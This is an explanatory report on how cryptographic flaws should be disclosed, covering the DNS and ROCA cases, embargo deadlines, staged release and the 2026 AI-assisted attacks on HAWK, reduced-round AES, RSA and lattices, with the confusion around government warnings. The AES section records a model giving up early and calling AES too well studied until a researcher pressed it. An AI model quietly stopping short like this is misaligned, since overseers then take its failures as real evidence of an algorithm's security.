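The domain name system, or DNS, translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. In early 2008 Dan Kaminsky, who had previously studied how to exploit MD5 collisions, found a way to make DNS servers accept false addresses, so that people who typed a bank's name could end up on a criminal's site. The weakness was in the protocol, and many vendors' servers had it.

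Kaminsky contacted CERT on March 19, and developers met at Microsoft at the end of the month. CERT then sent about 150 vendors a survey to find out who had written their own DNS software, without giving details of the flaw. Later it sent them a technical description and a timetable. The vendors released their patches together on July 8. The patches made each forgery attempt roughly 16,000 times less likely to succeed, but did not remove the weakness.

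Kaminsky planned to withhold the details until a conference on August 6, and asked other researchers not to speculate in public. The secret lasted 13 days, CircleID reported. On July 21 Halvar Flake, an expert in reverse engineering, posted a guess on his blog. eWeek reported that Matasano, a security company that knew the details, then confirmed the guess on its own blog. According to Dark Reading, Matasano's post also corrected some of what Flake had written.

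The embargo held for almost four months among a large number of competing companies, longer than many people would expect. It failed soon after the public announcement, once outsiders knew there was something to find and roughly where to look. But by then vendors had patches ready. If Flake had made his guess in May, most operators would have had no defence.

The vendors were also fortunate that a patched server could still communicate with an unpatched one, so operators did not all have to patch at the same time. DNSSEC, which some federal domains still lack, is a more thorough fix, but it requires domain owners to sign their records and server operators to check the signatures.

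### ROCA and Estonia's identity cards

Early in 2017, researchers at Masaryk University and two partner institutions discovered that chips made by the German company Infineon generated weak RSA keys, which let an attacker calculate the private key from the public one. The researchers estimated that this would cost $20,000 to $40,000 for a 2048-bit key and less than $100 for a 1024-bit key. The flaw, later named ROCA, was a bug in Infineon's code rather than a weakness in RSA itself. But the code was inside chips in identity cards, security tokens and laptops, which made it almost as hard to replace as an algorithm.

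The researchers told Infineon about the flaw in February and agreed to wait eight months. They announced it on October 16, with a tool for recognising weak keys, and presented the full attack at a conference on November 2. By then the cryptographers Daniel J. Bernstein and Tanja Lange had already worked out an attack from the limited information in the announcement.

Estonia had issued about 750,000 identity cards with these chips, enough for more than half its population. Estonians use the cards to sign contracts, log in to banks and vote online. The responsible agency heard about the flaw from the researchers on August 30, almost seven months after Infineon did and less than seven weeks before the announcement. The government told the public within a week and closed its online directory of public keys to make them harder for attackers to collect. It then offered an update that replaced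 the RSA keys with elliptic-curve keys, and on November 3 it suspended the certificates of cards that still had the old keys.

Estonia could move this fast because the chips already supported elliptic curves and owners could update their cards over the internet. Otherwise it would have had to manufacture hundreds of thousands of new cards. The eight-month embargo was long by the standards of disclosure policies, but most of it had passed before Estonia, one of the operators with the most work to do, learned of the flaw. A longer embargo helps only if the operators who need the time learn of the flaw early.

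### Why 90 days fails for an algorithm

With ROCA, a manufacturer could at least correct the code. FIRST defines a vulnerability as a weakness in software, hardware or a service, and a vendor as whoever developed or maintains the affected product or service. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies likewise cover flaws in software. Nobody maintains an algorithm's mathematics in that sense, so the weaknesses the two companies reported in December fall outside the ordinary scope of their published rules.

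A deadline puts pressure on a vendor because fixing the flaw in time avoids embarrassment. Nobody can fix a design weakness in time. After Microsoft set a date for abandoning SHA-1, public websites needed just over three years to leave it, about thirteen times as long as a 90-day deadline allows. Project Zero has published about one flaw in twenty without a fix, but a lab that applied the same deadline to a widely used algorithm would publish nearly every time while most users were still exposed. Those users would be harmed by a delay that most of them could not have prevented.

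Publication would also do more damage. Project Zero's argument that publishing an unfixed bug does little harm depends on attackers still having a lot of work to do and a fix arriving soon. The team notes that attackers prefer published flaws that need little further work, such as design flaws. A practical attack on an algorithm could work against every product that uses it, and would stay useful for years.

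Total secrecy is no more realistic. Suppose each party has a 1-in-1,000 chance of leaking the attack in any 90-day period. Over a five-year migration, or about twenty periods, 100 parties would have a 14 percent chance of keeping the secret. Ten parties would have an 82 percent chance, but they could not carry out the migration. The real risk per party is unknown, and this example leaves out independent discovery of the attack.

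A lab can avoid part of this problem by warning operators without describing the attack. Attackers can read a patch to see which lines of code the vendor changed, but if operators move from RSA to ML-KEM, attackers learn only that RSA may be weak. Many people can therefore work on the migration while very few know how the attack works.

Even a warning without details reveals more about an algorithm than about a program, though. Project Zero considers its early notices harmless because every complex program has flaws, so an attacker learns little from hearing of another. Specialists have studied the standard algorithms for decades without finding a practical attack on most of them. If a credible lab announced that it had one, attackers would learn that the search was worth funding. The lab would have to accept that risk, since operators can't replace an algorithm without knowing which one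 is vulnerable.

Existing policies deal with this kind of flaw only as an exception. CERT/CC extends its deadline when a standard has to change, and Anthropic will agree on a separate timetable with the vendor if a flaw requires a new specification. Neither policy specifies how long the extension should be, or who should negotiate it when there is no vendor. Project Zero's longest listed exception was 216 days, for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown. That would be too short even for an organised migration like the web's.

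### Why some deadline is still necessary

If a lab simply waits for everyone to migrate, people will tend to postpone the work because it has no deadline. The main defence against Kaminsky's attack had existed since 1999, when one DNS program adopted it. FIRST reports that its importance was discussed on public mailing lists, but many other developers added it only in 2008, after Kaminsky had shown a practical attack. FIRST's second example is httpoxy, a flaw in web software that was discovered in 2001 and rediscovered many times. It was not widely investigated until attackers were using it in 2016.

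A lab that waits also can't be sure that no one else has found the attack. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* reports that the security company Wiz independently discovered both PHP flaws. Those flaws were software bugs, and attacks on algorithms may be harder to rediscover, but a lab would take a large risk by relying on that throughout a ten-year migration.

Browser makers moved the web off SHA-1 by refusing to accept it after a set date, not by threatening to publish a better attack. An AI lab has no such power over other people's systems, so it depends on browser makers, standards bodies and regulators to set the dates. It can give them a reason to do so by warning them promptly, and it can commit to reviewing at fixed intervals whether to keep an attack secret.

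A lab could also announce when it will publish the method. This would show operators that the secrecy won't last forever, and would stop the lab from putting off the decision indefinitely. But a date years ahead is a guess about how fast others will migrate. If hospitals and power companies are late, the lab must either expose them to attack or break its promise, and then fewer people will believe the next date. SHAttered's 90-day delay in releasing its code was a much easier choice, because browsers had already begun to reject SHA-1.

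Conditions may work better than a date alone. Under OpenAI's plan for software flaws, the people handling a flaw would reconsider the timetable if the flaw leaked, if attackers began to use it, or if slow repairs increased the danger to users. For a flaw in an algorithm, a lab could add a condition based on measurable progress, such as the share of web traffic that no longer depends on the algorithm. That share would be a poor measure of progress in card terminals or industrial equipment, so someone would have to measure those separately.

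Researchers may worry that they will lose credit if someone else publishes during a long delay. Anthropic partly addresses this for software bugs by publishing a hash of each finding's details, often before it tells the maintainer, and revealing the details later so that anyone can check that they match the hash. A lab could do the same for an attack on an algorithm, to show that it had written the work down by a certain date. The hash would not show that the attack works, so governments and standards bodies would still need experts who had seen the method.

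## Staged release: the attacks that labs have published

A lab that finds an attack can release the details to different groups in stages, so that the people who have to replace the algorithm can start before everyone else learns how the attack works. Between July and November 2026, AI companies and their engineers published six results on cryptography that AI models had found or helped to find. None of them let anyone break an algorithm at a key size that standards still recommend, so they were fairly easy to release. Even so, they showed that experts can need longer to check an attack than a model needs to find it, and that rumours can spread before anyone has issued a warning. A more dangerous finding would make both problems worse.

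### From private checks to public code

A complete staged release has five steps:

1. Outside experts check the attack.
2. The lab tells the algorithm's designers, standards bodies and the largest operators.
3. The lab or a government warns the public without giving technical details.
4. The lab publishes a paper that explains the method.
5. The lab releases code that carries out the attack.

The later stages depend on the experts' check of the attack. If the attack works, defenders can use the experts' estimate of the computation it requires to judge how quickly they must move. If it doesn't work, the lab has spared them a false alarm. Attackers learn nothing as long as the experts keep quiet, but few people can judge an attack on a major algorithm, and their colleagues may notice when several of them are busy with something they won't discuss.

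Telling designers, standards bodies and large operators about an attack before publishing it gives them time to respond. Designers may find a repair, or a mistake in the attack. Standards bodies can start on a replacement, and browser makers can prepare to switch. A long notice period helps little if the people who need to act don't get it, as Estonia found with the ROCA flaw. Attackers can also learn from how these organisations react. If a standards body drops a candidate without explanation, a foreign intelligence service may guess why.

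A public warning lets everyone else begin, at the price of telling attackers where to look.

Publishing a paper lets other cryptographers confirm the claim, check whether related algorithms share the weakness, and design successors that avoid it. They can also build detectors like the one that recognises SHA-1 collisions. But attackers who employ specialists get the method at the same time.

Code helps defenders less than the paper does. They can use it to test their own systems and convince colleagues who still doubt the attack, but attackers without specialists gain the most from it. The researchers who forged a certificate authority in 2008 released their software three months after their paper. That delay was useful because skilled people then needed weeks to turn a paper into a program. An attacker with a capable AI model may now need only days, so a lab should hold back the paper until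 it would be willing to release the code as well.

### HAWK, a candidate that nobody used

HAWK entered the competition that NIST opened in 2022 for additional post-quantum signatures. Its designers, including Leo Ducas of CWI and Leiden University, aimed for the greatest possible efficiency and knew this was risky. The scheme had reached the third round when Claude Mythos Preview attacked it.

The person directing the model was a theoretical computer scientist with no special knowledge of lattices, the mathematics HAWK depends on. Several copies of the model worked in parallel, and the human mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. One copy rejected the decisive idea as infeasible, but another pursued it, and after exchanging messages the two agreed that it worked. Anthropic estimates that finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours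 and cost roughly $100,000 at the prices it charges customers. The attack reduced the number of operations needed to break the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 to 2^38.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and gave advance copies to partners in the US government and industry. On July 28 it posted the attack to NIST's public mailing list and released a paper with working code. The designers withdrew HAWK from the competition the next day, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026).

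The public got the warning, the paper and the code together. This was reasonable because HAWK had no users whom criminals could attack with the code. The designers needed the notice in June to check the attack and decide what to do. Longer secrecy would have wasted the time of other reviewers in the competition, who were still studying a scheme that Anthropic knew to be weak.

It might not have lasted long anyway. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, Ducas recalls three or four earlier attacks that came very close. Daan van Gent, who had worked on one with Ludo Pulles, thought only a modest step was missing. A human researcher reached similar results later that week, though knowing that an attack existed may have helped.

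It is also much cheaper to find a design weakness before anyone depends on the algorithm. If NIST had standardised HAWK first, an attack in 2030 would have forced manufacturers and operators to migrate again. The $100,000 that Anthropic spent is far less than that migration would have cost, so labs have good reason to run their strongest models on every candidate while NIST is still choosing.

### AES and the shortage of checkers

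The attack on weakened AES cost about the same as the HAWK attack, but people needed much longer to check it. The model's early runs involved little effort and ended with the conclusion that AES was too well studied for it to find anything. An Anthropic researcher told it that models tend to give up on such problems, and sent a few more messages urging it to look for original ideas. Three days after the last message, it found the main idea. It had written about a billion tokens (word fragments) by the time it had refined the attack.

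Two Anthropic researchers, neither of them a cryptographer, spent nearly a month checking the attack. The work took several hundred hours, including learning the field and preparing the paper. Because they could not run the attack, they had to work through every step of the reasoning and the estimate of the computing resources it would need.

A month's delay did no harm here. With a practical attack on an algorithm in use, the lab would face a harder choice. If it warned operators before the check was complete, banks might rush a migration because of an error in a model's algebra, and fewer of them would believe the next warning. If it waited, operators would lose a month they could have spent migrating. Outside specialists could speed up the check, but each of them could also leak the attack.

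The problem grows with the number of findings. Suppose a model produces one such attack a week and a pair of researchers needs four weeks to check each one. After a year, the pair will have checked 13 attacks and 39 will be waiting. The lab would need four pairs to keep up, and other labs would be competing for the same researchers. Anthropic expects academic cryptography to soon face the overload that software maintainers already have with bug reports.

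A lab with such a queue should start with the attacks that would do the most harm if they were correct, even when they are hard to check. It will be tempted to start with those that are easiest to confirm. Anthropic, for example, was much more confident in its result on the cipher LEA than in the AES attack, because it could test the LEA result by picking a random key and watching the program recover it. When a potentially very harmful attack is hard to check, it also seems better to tell a standards body early that an unconfirmed result exists, and to let its experts join the check, than to keep the first two steps strictly separate.

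Computers can do some of the work. A model can write its argument in a formal language that software checks line by line. People must still confirm that the checked statement is the one that matters for security, which takes expertise but much less time. Designers can help by defining small versions of their algorithms, as HAWK's designers did, so that people can run new attacks on them.

Anthropic published the AES paper and a record of the model's reasoning when it found the main idea, and its blog post quoted the researcher's messages. Anthropic and academics at three universities also released CryptanalysisBench, a public set of ciphers for measuring how well models do cryptanalysis. None of this endangers AES, but readers learned that a model could produce expert-level attacks for people without expert training, and roughly what that cost. Attackers could learn this too, although at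 the time they would have needed access to a similarly strong model to act on it.

### Factoring records and 1024-bit RSA

An RSA public key contains a large number that is the product of two primes. Anyone who finds the primes can calculate the private key. In 1991 the company RSA Security published a list of such products as a challenge, and researchers have used them to measure progress ever since. The record had stood at 250 decimal digits, or 829 bits, since 2020.

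On September 3, 2026, Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit number on X with the words "divides RSA-260". Cook (2026) noted that day, in *New RSA number factored*, that RSA-260 has 260 digits, or 862 bits. Lu didn't explain how he had found the factor, beyond an apparent joke about paper and pencil. Anyone could still check it, because a computer can do the division at once. Lu also couldn't have cheated by choosing a number whose factors he already knew, since RSA Security had chosen it decades earlier.

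The missing method caused confusion about whether AI was involved. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* reported that Lu had apparently not used AI, but mentioned conflicting reports from Cognition's AI agent. kjfriedo's later article, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, credited AI agents and graphics processors. This detail mattered because defenders can predict less from a record that depends on one person's patience than from one that others can repeat with the same tools.

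The record was broken again sixteen days later, when Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, published the two factors of an 896-bit number from the same list. Stephen Weis, who works at Anthropic, had used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors. According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), the computation took ten days and about 30 years of processor time. That is equivalent to about 1,100 processors running continuously.

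These numbers are smaller than any RSA key that a careful operator would use, but factoring them helps to estimate the risk to the 1024-bit keys that survive in old equipment. By the usual formula, a 1024-bit key would take about thirty times as much work to factor as RSA-896, so an owner of 10,000 processors could break one in about a month. Ivezic reports that Weis considers such keys vulnerable to many organisations with large fleets of these processors. A 2048-bit key remains out of reach for ordinary computers because its security level is 32 bits higher, which means about four billion times as much work.

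In November Google DeepMind published two further results on 1024-bit RSA keys. *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the company's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found ways to forge signatures and factor keys with less computation. *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the computation fell by a factor of 3.5, which is less than two bits of security, and that forging a single signature takes four billion requests. If those requests go to the device that holds the key, an attacker sending a thousand a second would need about 46 days, and the owner could stop the attack by limiting how many requests the device answers.

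It makes sense to publish attacks on an already deprecated algorithm immediately. Operators have been told for years to stop using it, and no lab could find and privately warn every owner of an old key. Publishing an attack's estimated cost may persuade some of them to act, as the estimate for a SHA-1 collision did in 2015. Equipment that cannot change its keys will be somewhat easier to attack in the meantime, but secrecy would protect it only until someone else ran similar software on enough processors.

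### The lattice results

The most delicate of the six releases concerned the post-quantum standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Both are based on lattices, which are regular grids of points, here in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Their lattices have extra algebraic structure that saves computation and storage, and cryptographers had long wondered whether an attacker could exploit that structure.

Unreleased Claude models found a way to do so on a quantum computer, at least in theory. The number of operations needed to attack such a scheme depends on a size parameter, n. With the older attacks, the security level grows roughly in proportion to n. With the new attack, it grows only with the square of the logarithm of n. As an illustration, suppose that at n = 256 an old attack needs 2^140 operations and the new one 2^1000. At n = 4096 the exponents would be nearly equal, at 2240 and 2250, and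 at n = 8192 the new attack would need far fewer operations, about 2^2641 against 2^4480.

ML-KEM and ML-DSA never reach that region, because they keep n at 256 and become stronger by combining more components of that size. CIRG, a new group of independent cryptographers, calculated in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, to break the smallest versions of the standards. The older attacks need far fewer operations and are still impossible to carry out.

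Anthropic shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government on November 16 and published the papers on November 30 (Otto, 2026, *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*). Three more papers released the same day strengthened the case for lattices without the extra structure, which make slower cryptography but may give attackers less to work with. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi called the main result very significant, while Yael Tauman Kalai of MIT said it would not threaten today's encryption and a US government source called it theoretical (Constantin, 2026, *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’*). These judgements can all be right, because the attack changes what cryptographers believe about the mathematics but does not let anyone decrypt more than they already could.

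On Saturday, November 28, before the two weeks were over, the Guardian reported rumours of important cryptographic findings at AI labs. Speculation spread on social media that weekend, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase told customers that it knew of no specific, immediate threat. The papers published on Monday could not settle the speculation, because the findings that Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed five days later were separate. Once the public knows that labs hold back some attacks, it cannot easily tell whether a publication covers everything the labs have found.

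Publishing was still the better choice. Companies are now deciding which version of ML-KEM to build into products that may last fifteen years, and they can easily respond to the result by choosing larger keys or a hybrid. The review group expects other researchers to improve the attack soon. If that work leads to a practical threat, defenders will be better off having it happen in public and before most equipment has switched to ML-KEM.

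### The six releases compared

The table sets out how each finding reached the public.

| Finding | Status of the algorithm | Who heard first | Notice | What the finders published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK, July | Not yet in use | Designers, US government, industry partners | At least four weeks | Paper and code |
| AES with 7 of 10 rounds, July | Full version in use and unaffected | Academics, US government, industry partners | Not clear | Paper and a record of the model's reasoning |
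| RSA-260, September | Key size long obsolete | Apparently nobody | None | One factor |
| RSA-896, September | Key size long obsolete | Apparently nobody | None | Both factors |
| 1024-bit RSA, November | Deprecated | Not clear | Not clear | Two cheaper attacks |
| Lattices, November | In use and spreading | Independent cryptographers, US government | 14 days | Papers |

HAWK is the easiest of the four situations described earlier, an algorithm that is not yet in use. The three RSA results concern deprecated keys. The AES attack fits none of the four because it doesn't break full AES. A practical attack on full AES could be among the worst cases, since there is no other standard general-purpose cipher ready to replace it and a longer key might not be enough.

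The lattice standards are ML-DSA for signatures and ML-KEM for key agreement. SLH-DSA could already replace ML-DSA, but HQC, the backup for ML-KEM, has far less support in browsers and servers, so key agreement is closer than signatures to having no replacement.

The designers of an algorithm with no users had at least four weeks' notice, while the experts reviewing a result on standards that protect much of the web had two. No operator had to change equipment before publication in either case, so the notice only had to be long enough for people to check the work. Two weeks was little time for that, and the reviewers called their assessment "initial". Neither period would be nearly long enough for an attack that operators did have to act on.

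### The Cryptography Incident Review Group

The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) advises on how to disclose a break, inform the people it affects and plan for more resilient systems. It lists 21 members, including Dan Boneh of Stanford, Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins, Phong Nguyen of Inria in Paris and Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM Research. They all serve in a personal capacity. Two-thirds of them work at American universities, and the rest are mostly in Europe.

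The public learned of the group when Weis, who had factored RSA-896, mentioned it on X during the weekend of rumours. Its website showed 21 well-known names and a statement marked as forthcoming, which encouraged people to think that something serious had happened. Weis had to explain that CIRG was "not an Anthropic group" and that he had not meant to hint at anything. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, reported at the time that the group had not explained how it chooses incidents, how it will publish findings or whether it has any formal authority. A permanent group that met regularly and sometimes reported nothing would reveal much less by meeting.

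CIRG's first statement was still useful. It came out on the same day as Anthropic's papers, so readers did not have to depend on the company's account of how dangerous its result was. CIRG recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because RSA and elliptic curves could be broken by a far smaller quantum computer than the new attack requires. Without that advice, some organisations would probably have taken the lattice papers as a reason to wait. CIRG also recommended the highest security level that each application can support, hybrids that combine different kinds of mathematics, and more standards based on diverse designs, even if they are less efficient.

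The group depends on labs to consult it. It could assess the lattice results because Anthropic had sent drafts to several of its members, but a lab that did not want their opinion could choose not to ask. Many members also specialise in the fields they would have to judge. They understand lattice cryptography better than almost anyone, but some have spent much of their careers on it, which could bias them. The detailed reasoning in the statement is the best safeguard against bias because other cryptographers can check it against the published papers, which they could not do if the attack stayed secret.

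CIRG also asked labs to report what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had spent on each. Cryptographers trust an algorithm because skilled people have failed to break it, so a model's failures are evidence too. Anthropic had said in November that it had found no better attack using ordinary computers on mainstream lattice schemes, and no better quantum attack on the unstructured ones. CIRG counted this as meaningful support for the unstructured schemes.

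The AES work shows why such a report has to state how much effort was made. If Anthropic had stopped after the model's first runs, it could truthfully have said that AES with seven rounds had resisted attack. A few messages and several days later, that statement would have been false. A useful report would name the model, the money spent, the instructions given and how hard people pressed the model to continue when it stopped.

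Reports of failed attacks also carry a risk that CIRG's statement does not discuss. If a lab regularly lists the algorithms that resisted, an attacker can look for the one that is missing. A lab could reduce this risk by reporting late, by covering only some of its tests, or by giving the full list to a standards body and publishing a summary. Each of these weakens the public evidence. For candidates that nobody uses yet, the lab can publish everything, because it would announce a successful attack on them anyway.

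### Proving that an attack exists

When a lab warns of an attack without publishing the method, people have to take its word for it. A zero-knowledge proof might remove this problem, because it lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing why. In March 2026 Google used one to announce a more efficient way for future quantum computers to attack elliptic curves. Google estimated that early machines of the right kind could break a key in as little as nine minutes, but it kept the attack's design secret.

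The security company Trail of Bits examined Google's proof. Its *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains how such a proof works, using a program that adds two numbers. Suppose someone secretly enters 2 and 3 and publishes the answer, 5, together with a proof. Anyone can verify that the program ran correctly and produced 5, but the proof doesn't reveal whether the inputs were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. Software translates each step of the program into equations that link the computer's state before the step to its state afterwards. The proof shows that all the equations hold without revealing the values in them. Producing the proof takes a lot of computing.

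In Google's case, the secret input was a quantum circuit, a list of operations for a quantum computer. The public program was a simulator that tested the circuit. An ordinary computer cannot simulate most quantum circuits, but it can simulate the limited kind that Google used for this part of the attack. The simulator ran the circuit on 9,024 random inputs, checked the answers, and counted the operations and the qubits, the quantum computer's units of memory. Its public output gave upper limits for these counts.

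Random tests can miss rare errors. If the circuit gave a wrong answer for a fraction e of all inputs, it would pass all 9,024 tests with probability (1 − e)^9024. That probability is about one in 8,000 for a circuit that fails on one input in a thousand, and 41 percent for one that fails on one in ten thousand. Such rare errors matter little here, since the quantum attack still works if the circuit occasionally fails.

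Two weeks after Google's announcement, Trail of Bits published its own proof, claiming a better circuit. The claim was false, but Google's software accepted the proof.

| Resource | Google's circuit with fewer costly operations | Google's circuit with fewer qubits | Trail of Bits' false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| All operations | 17 million | 17 million | 8.3 million |
| Qubits | 1,425 | 1,175 | 1,164 |
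| Toffoli gates, the costly operations | 2.1 million | 2.7 million | 0 |

The company had found bugs in the simulator. One let a specially prepared circuit perform Toffoli gates without the program counting them, which left about six million out of the total. Another let circuits use operations that no real quantum computer could carry out. The company could have claimed any number of Toffoli gates. A claim of zero would have made experts suspicious at once, but someone who wanted to frighten a cryptocurrency's owners, for example, would have picked a believable number.

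Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims were unaffected. The bugs were in the implementation, not the mathematics behind the proof, so the episode does not rule out zero-knowledge proofs as a way to announce an attack. But such a proof requires people to trust the simulator, the programming language it is written in and the software that produces the proof, instead of experts who have read the method. Trail of Bits could find the bugs only because Google had published the simulator with good instructions. A lab that wants to use such a proof should release the checking program and invite people to fool it well before anyone has to make decisions based on the result.

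A lab could publish a proof of this kind after the public warning and before the paper. It could give browser makers and regulators a reason to set dates while very few people know the method. It does not help designers avoid the weakness in the next algorithm, and Trail of Bits writes that it cannot replace eventual disclosure. It also reveals more than its name suggests, because Trail of Bits could work out from Google's published totals and the earlier literature which known obstacles the secret circuit must have overcome. Specialists working for attackers could do the same and would know exactly what result to aim for.

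If an attack already runs on ordinary computers, a lab can prove that it works without revealing how. It can solve a challenge that somebody else has set, as Lu did with RSA-260, or forge a signature on a message that an outsider chooses. Both methods are simpler because they don't depend on complicated new software. But they require an attack that is practical to carry out, in which case the algorithm's users are already in danger.

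Purely theoretical attacks are the hardest to prove in this way. Nobody can run the AES attack on a challenge, and no simulator can test it on a few thousand inputs. The lab would first have to write the whole argument in a form that a computer can check, and then prove that it has that document. Specialists would still have to agree that the claim proved in the document describes a real weakness.

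## The weaknesses reported to the US government in 2026

Any cryptographer can read and check the papers on HAWK and lattices, but almost nobody outside Anthropic, OpenAI and a few government offices has seen the work behind the weaknesses that the two companies reported to the US government. By December 7, no official text had named an affected algorithm. The public learned of the findings in pieces, during a week of rumours, press reports and official statements that readers easily confused with one another.

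### A weekend of rumours

The most alarming rumour of November 28 and 29 was that an AI lab had found a fast way to factor large numbers and could break RSA with 2048-bit keys. Elon Musk wrote that he had heard the rumour "from a few people", according to *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026). Otto noted at the time that no company had announced such a result, and Coinbase added that nobody had publicly broken the signature scheme of a major blockchain. Anthropic did not answer Otto's request for comment.

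On Monday, November 30, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security announced that its experts were "intensively reviewing" the claims about RSA-2048. The review added no evidence, because a national security agency has to look into such a claim whether or not it finds it likely. According to the full headline of Tangermann's article, the agency was warning that RSA may have been cracked, but the article itself reported only the review. The rumour now seemed to have official backing, even though nobody had produced any new facts.

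Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported the same day that Anthropic was planning an announcement about post-quantum encryption. That report was correct, and the lattice papers came out that Monday. The papers did not concern factoring, and no official text from the following week confirmed the claim about RSA-2048.

A lab that holds a secret attack can't easily correct a false rumour. Suppose it has broken one algorithm and people online are talking about another. If it denies the rumour, reporters will ask about other algorithms until it declines to answer, and that refusal will suggest which one is broken. The safest policy is to refuse all such questions from the start. False rumours then go uncorrected, but a lab's silence about an algorithm is not evidence that the algorithm is weak.

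### Two US warnings on one day

On Wednesday, December 2, the White House cyber office, the NSA and CISA confirmed in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They did not confirm the rumours about what the companies had found. The disclosure appears in the fifth paragraph of the statement, after four on American leadership, cooperation with industry and "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for advanced AI. After consulting the companies, the three offices saw no immediate and widespread threat, but they wanted industry and government to upgrade quickly.

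Read literally, that phrase rules out only a threat that is both immediate and widespread. It does not rule out a threat to a few targets now, or to many targets some years from now. Three offices had to agree on the wording, so the choice of "and" may not be significant, but they could have expected worried readers to examine every word.

The NSA also issued its own, more urgent notice to operators of national security systems, the government's classified and military networks. The agency told them to speed up their migration immediately. It called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, "a significant threat" and left out the joint statement's reassurance. It said operators should list the cryptography they depend on, prepare to replace hardware where necessary, and prioritize the signatures that protect a device's built-in software, because those may be impossible to change later.

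Matishak and Martin pointed out that day that the guidance published with the notice tells operators to find and remove several encryption methods but does not describe any of them as broken or weakened. None of those methods is approved for national security systems, so the NSA would have had reason to want them removed even without a new discovery.

The two warnings are compatible. Classified networks hold information that must stay secret for decades, and they attract the most capable adversaries, so the NSA can reasonably hurry their operators while seeing no emergency for everyone else. But someone who read only the notice would have been much more alarmed than someone who read only the joint statement. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, tried to calm people down. According to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), he thought readers were making too much of the advisories, which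 he saw as describing a strategic priority and not a tactical emergency.

Late that evening, eight companies endorsed the government's guidance in a two-sentence statement. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. They supported moving to NIST's post-quantum standards as soon as possible and promised to help. They did not mention any discovery, although two of the eight had found the weaknesses themselves.

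The endorsement mattered because these companies supply much of the software and cloud computing through which everyone else will get the new algorithms. It also added to the worry, because competitors rarely issue joint statements and the companies gave no reason for the hurry. Oreskovic (2026), in *Amazon, Apple, OpenAI, Anthropic and other top AI and tech companies*, reported that many observers wondered whether AI was already a danger to existing encryption.

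### Britain and NIST respond

On Thursday the Financial Times reported that models at OpenAI and Anthropic had found the weaknesses, before either company had said so publicly. The NSA had briefed the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told the newspaper that the discovery was new and valid but posed no immediate threat. The centre added that the discovery concerned algorithms in current use other than the lattice-based ones, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*.

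Whitehouse's remark was probably the most informative statement of the week. Until then, the public had only the US government's word that the discoveries were real, and the alarm could have come from an error in a model's reasoning. The UK centre works closely with the NSA and learned of the finding from it, so its opinion is less independent than a review by academic cryptographers would be. But the centre has its own specialists, and it would lose credibility if the finding turned out to be wrong.

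NIST published its statement at 5:33 that afternoon. Soghoian reports that NIST told organisations to accelerate their migration, was assessing whether the older standards were still adequate, and would soon release a stricter timetable for retiring them. He criticises the statement for its omissions, including its failure to name any algorithm. NIST did not link to it from its home page or news pages. Its declaration of confidence covers the post-quantum standards and the research that Anthropic had "reported", which appears to mean the published lattice papers. NIST did not discuss the findings the companies had disclosed privately.

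### Two findings in one story

By then many people had confused two separate pieces of research. Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography on Monday, and the NSA had warned of discoveries by AI companies on Wednesday. Slashdot's *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) linked the NSA's phrase "recent discoveries" to the site's earlier story about the lattice papers. The specialist reporters Matishak and Martin wrote that it was unclear whether the agencies meant Anthropic's research, but they noted two signs that the agencies might have meant something else. The NSA had referred to "companies" in the plural, and its guidance left the lattice-based standards unchanged.

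Believing that both announcements concerned the same research could have done harm. The lattice papers gave a reason to be a little less confident in ML-KEM and ML-DSA over the long run, while the NSA wanted everyone to adopt those standards immediately. Someone who confused the two would conclude that the government was recommending algorithms that AI had just weakened. A cautious bank might then have delayed adopting them.

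NIST did little to separate the two. Its statement opens by mentioning recent reports "from Anthropic and the NSA" together. NIST did express confidence in the post-quantum standards, which answered the practical question of whether the recommended replacement was still sound. Anthropic and OpenAI clarified on Saturday that their findings were unrelated to the lattice papers, and that the new standards rest on different mathematics without the same weaknesses.

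That clarification came three days after the warning and five days after the papers. Anthropic could not reasonably have included it in the papers, because mentioning unrelated weaknesses would have revealed that they existed before the government was ready to warn anyone. That reason no longer applied from Wednesday on. One more sentence in the joint statement or in the eight companies' endorsement would have prevented most of the confusion and given attackers very little information. The companies were consulting the government on what to disclose and when, so it is unclear who was responsible for the delay.

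### What the two companies confirmed

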